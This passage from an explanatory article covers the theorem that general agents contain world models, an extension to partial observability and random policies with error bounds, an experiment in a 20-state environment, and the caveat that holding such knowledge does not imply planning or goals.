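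The original theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. An agent that randomises can divide its choices between options, but it must still favour the better option when the odds are clearly unequal. The proof for random policies in fully visible environments requires the agent to achieve each goal with more than half the highest possible probability, and its guarantee is looser. For a transition probability of 0.9, goals with 101 steps and an agent that achieves at least 90% of the highest possible probability, the error is at most about 0.085, compared with 0.045 in the original theorem. Cifuentes also shows that competence at a much smaller set of goals is enough.

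In one experiment, Richens and colleagues tested an agent in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agent did not meet the theorem's assumptions, because it failed completely at some goals of every length they tested. The transition probabilities they recovered were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agent learned to handle longer goals. However, Richens and colleagues also prove that a policy can be optimal for every goal that must be achieved on the next move and still reveal nothing about the transition probabilities.

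Richens and colleagues stress that the theorem shows only that the policy contains the information, not that the agent plans with its model. The theorem also doesn't cover where goals come from. An agent can therefore have knowledge of the world without pursuing a goal. For example, a goal-conditioned policy that encodes the whole corridor doesn't produce any particular behaviour until someone gives it a goal.
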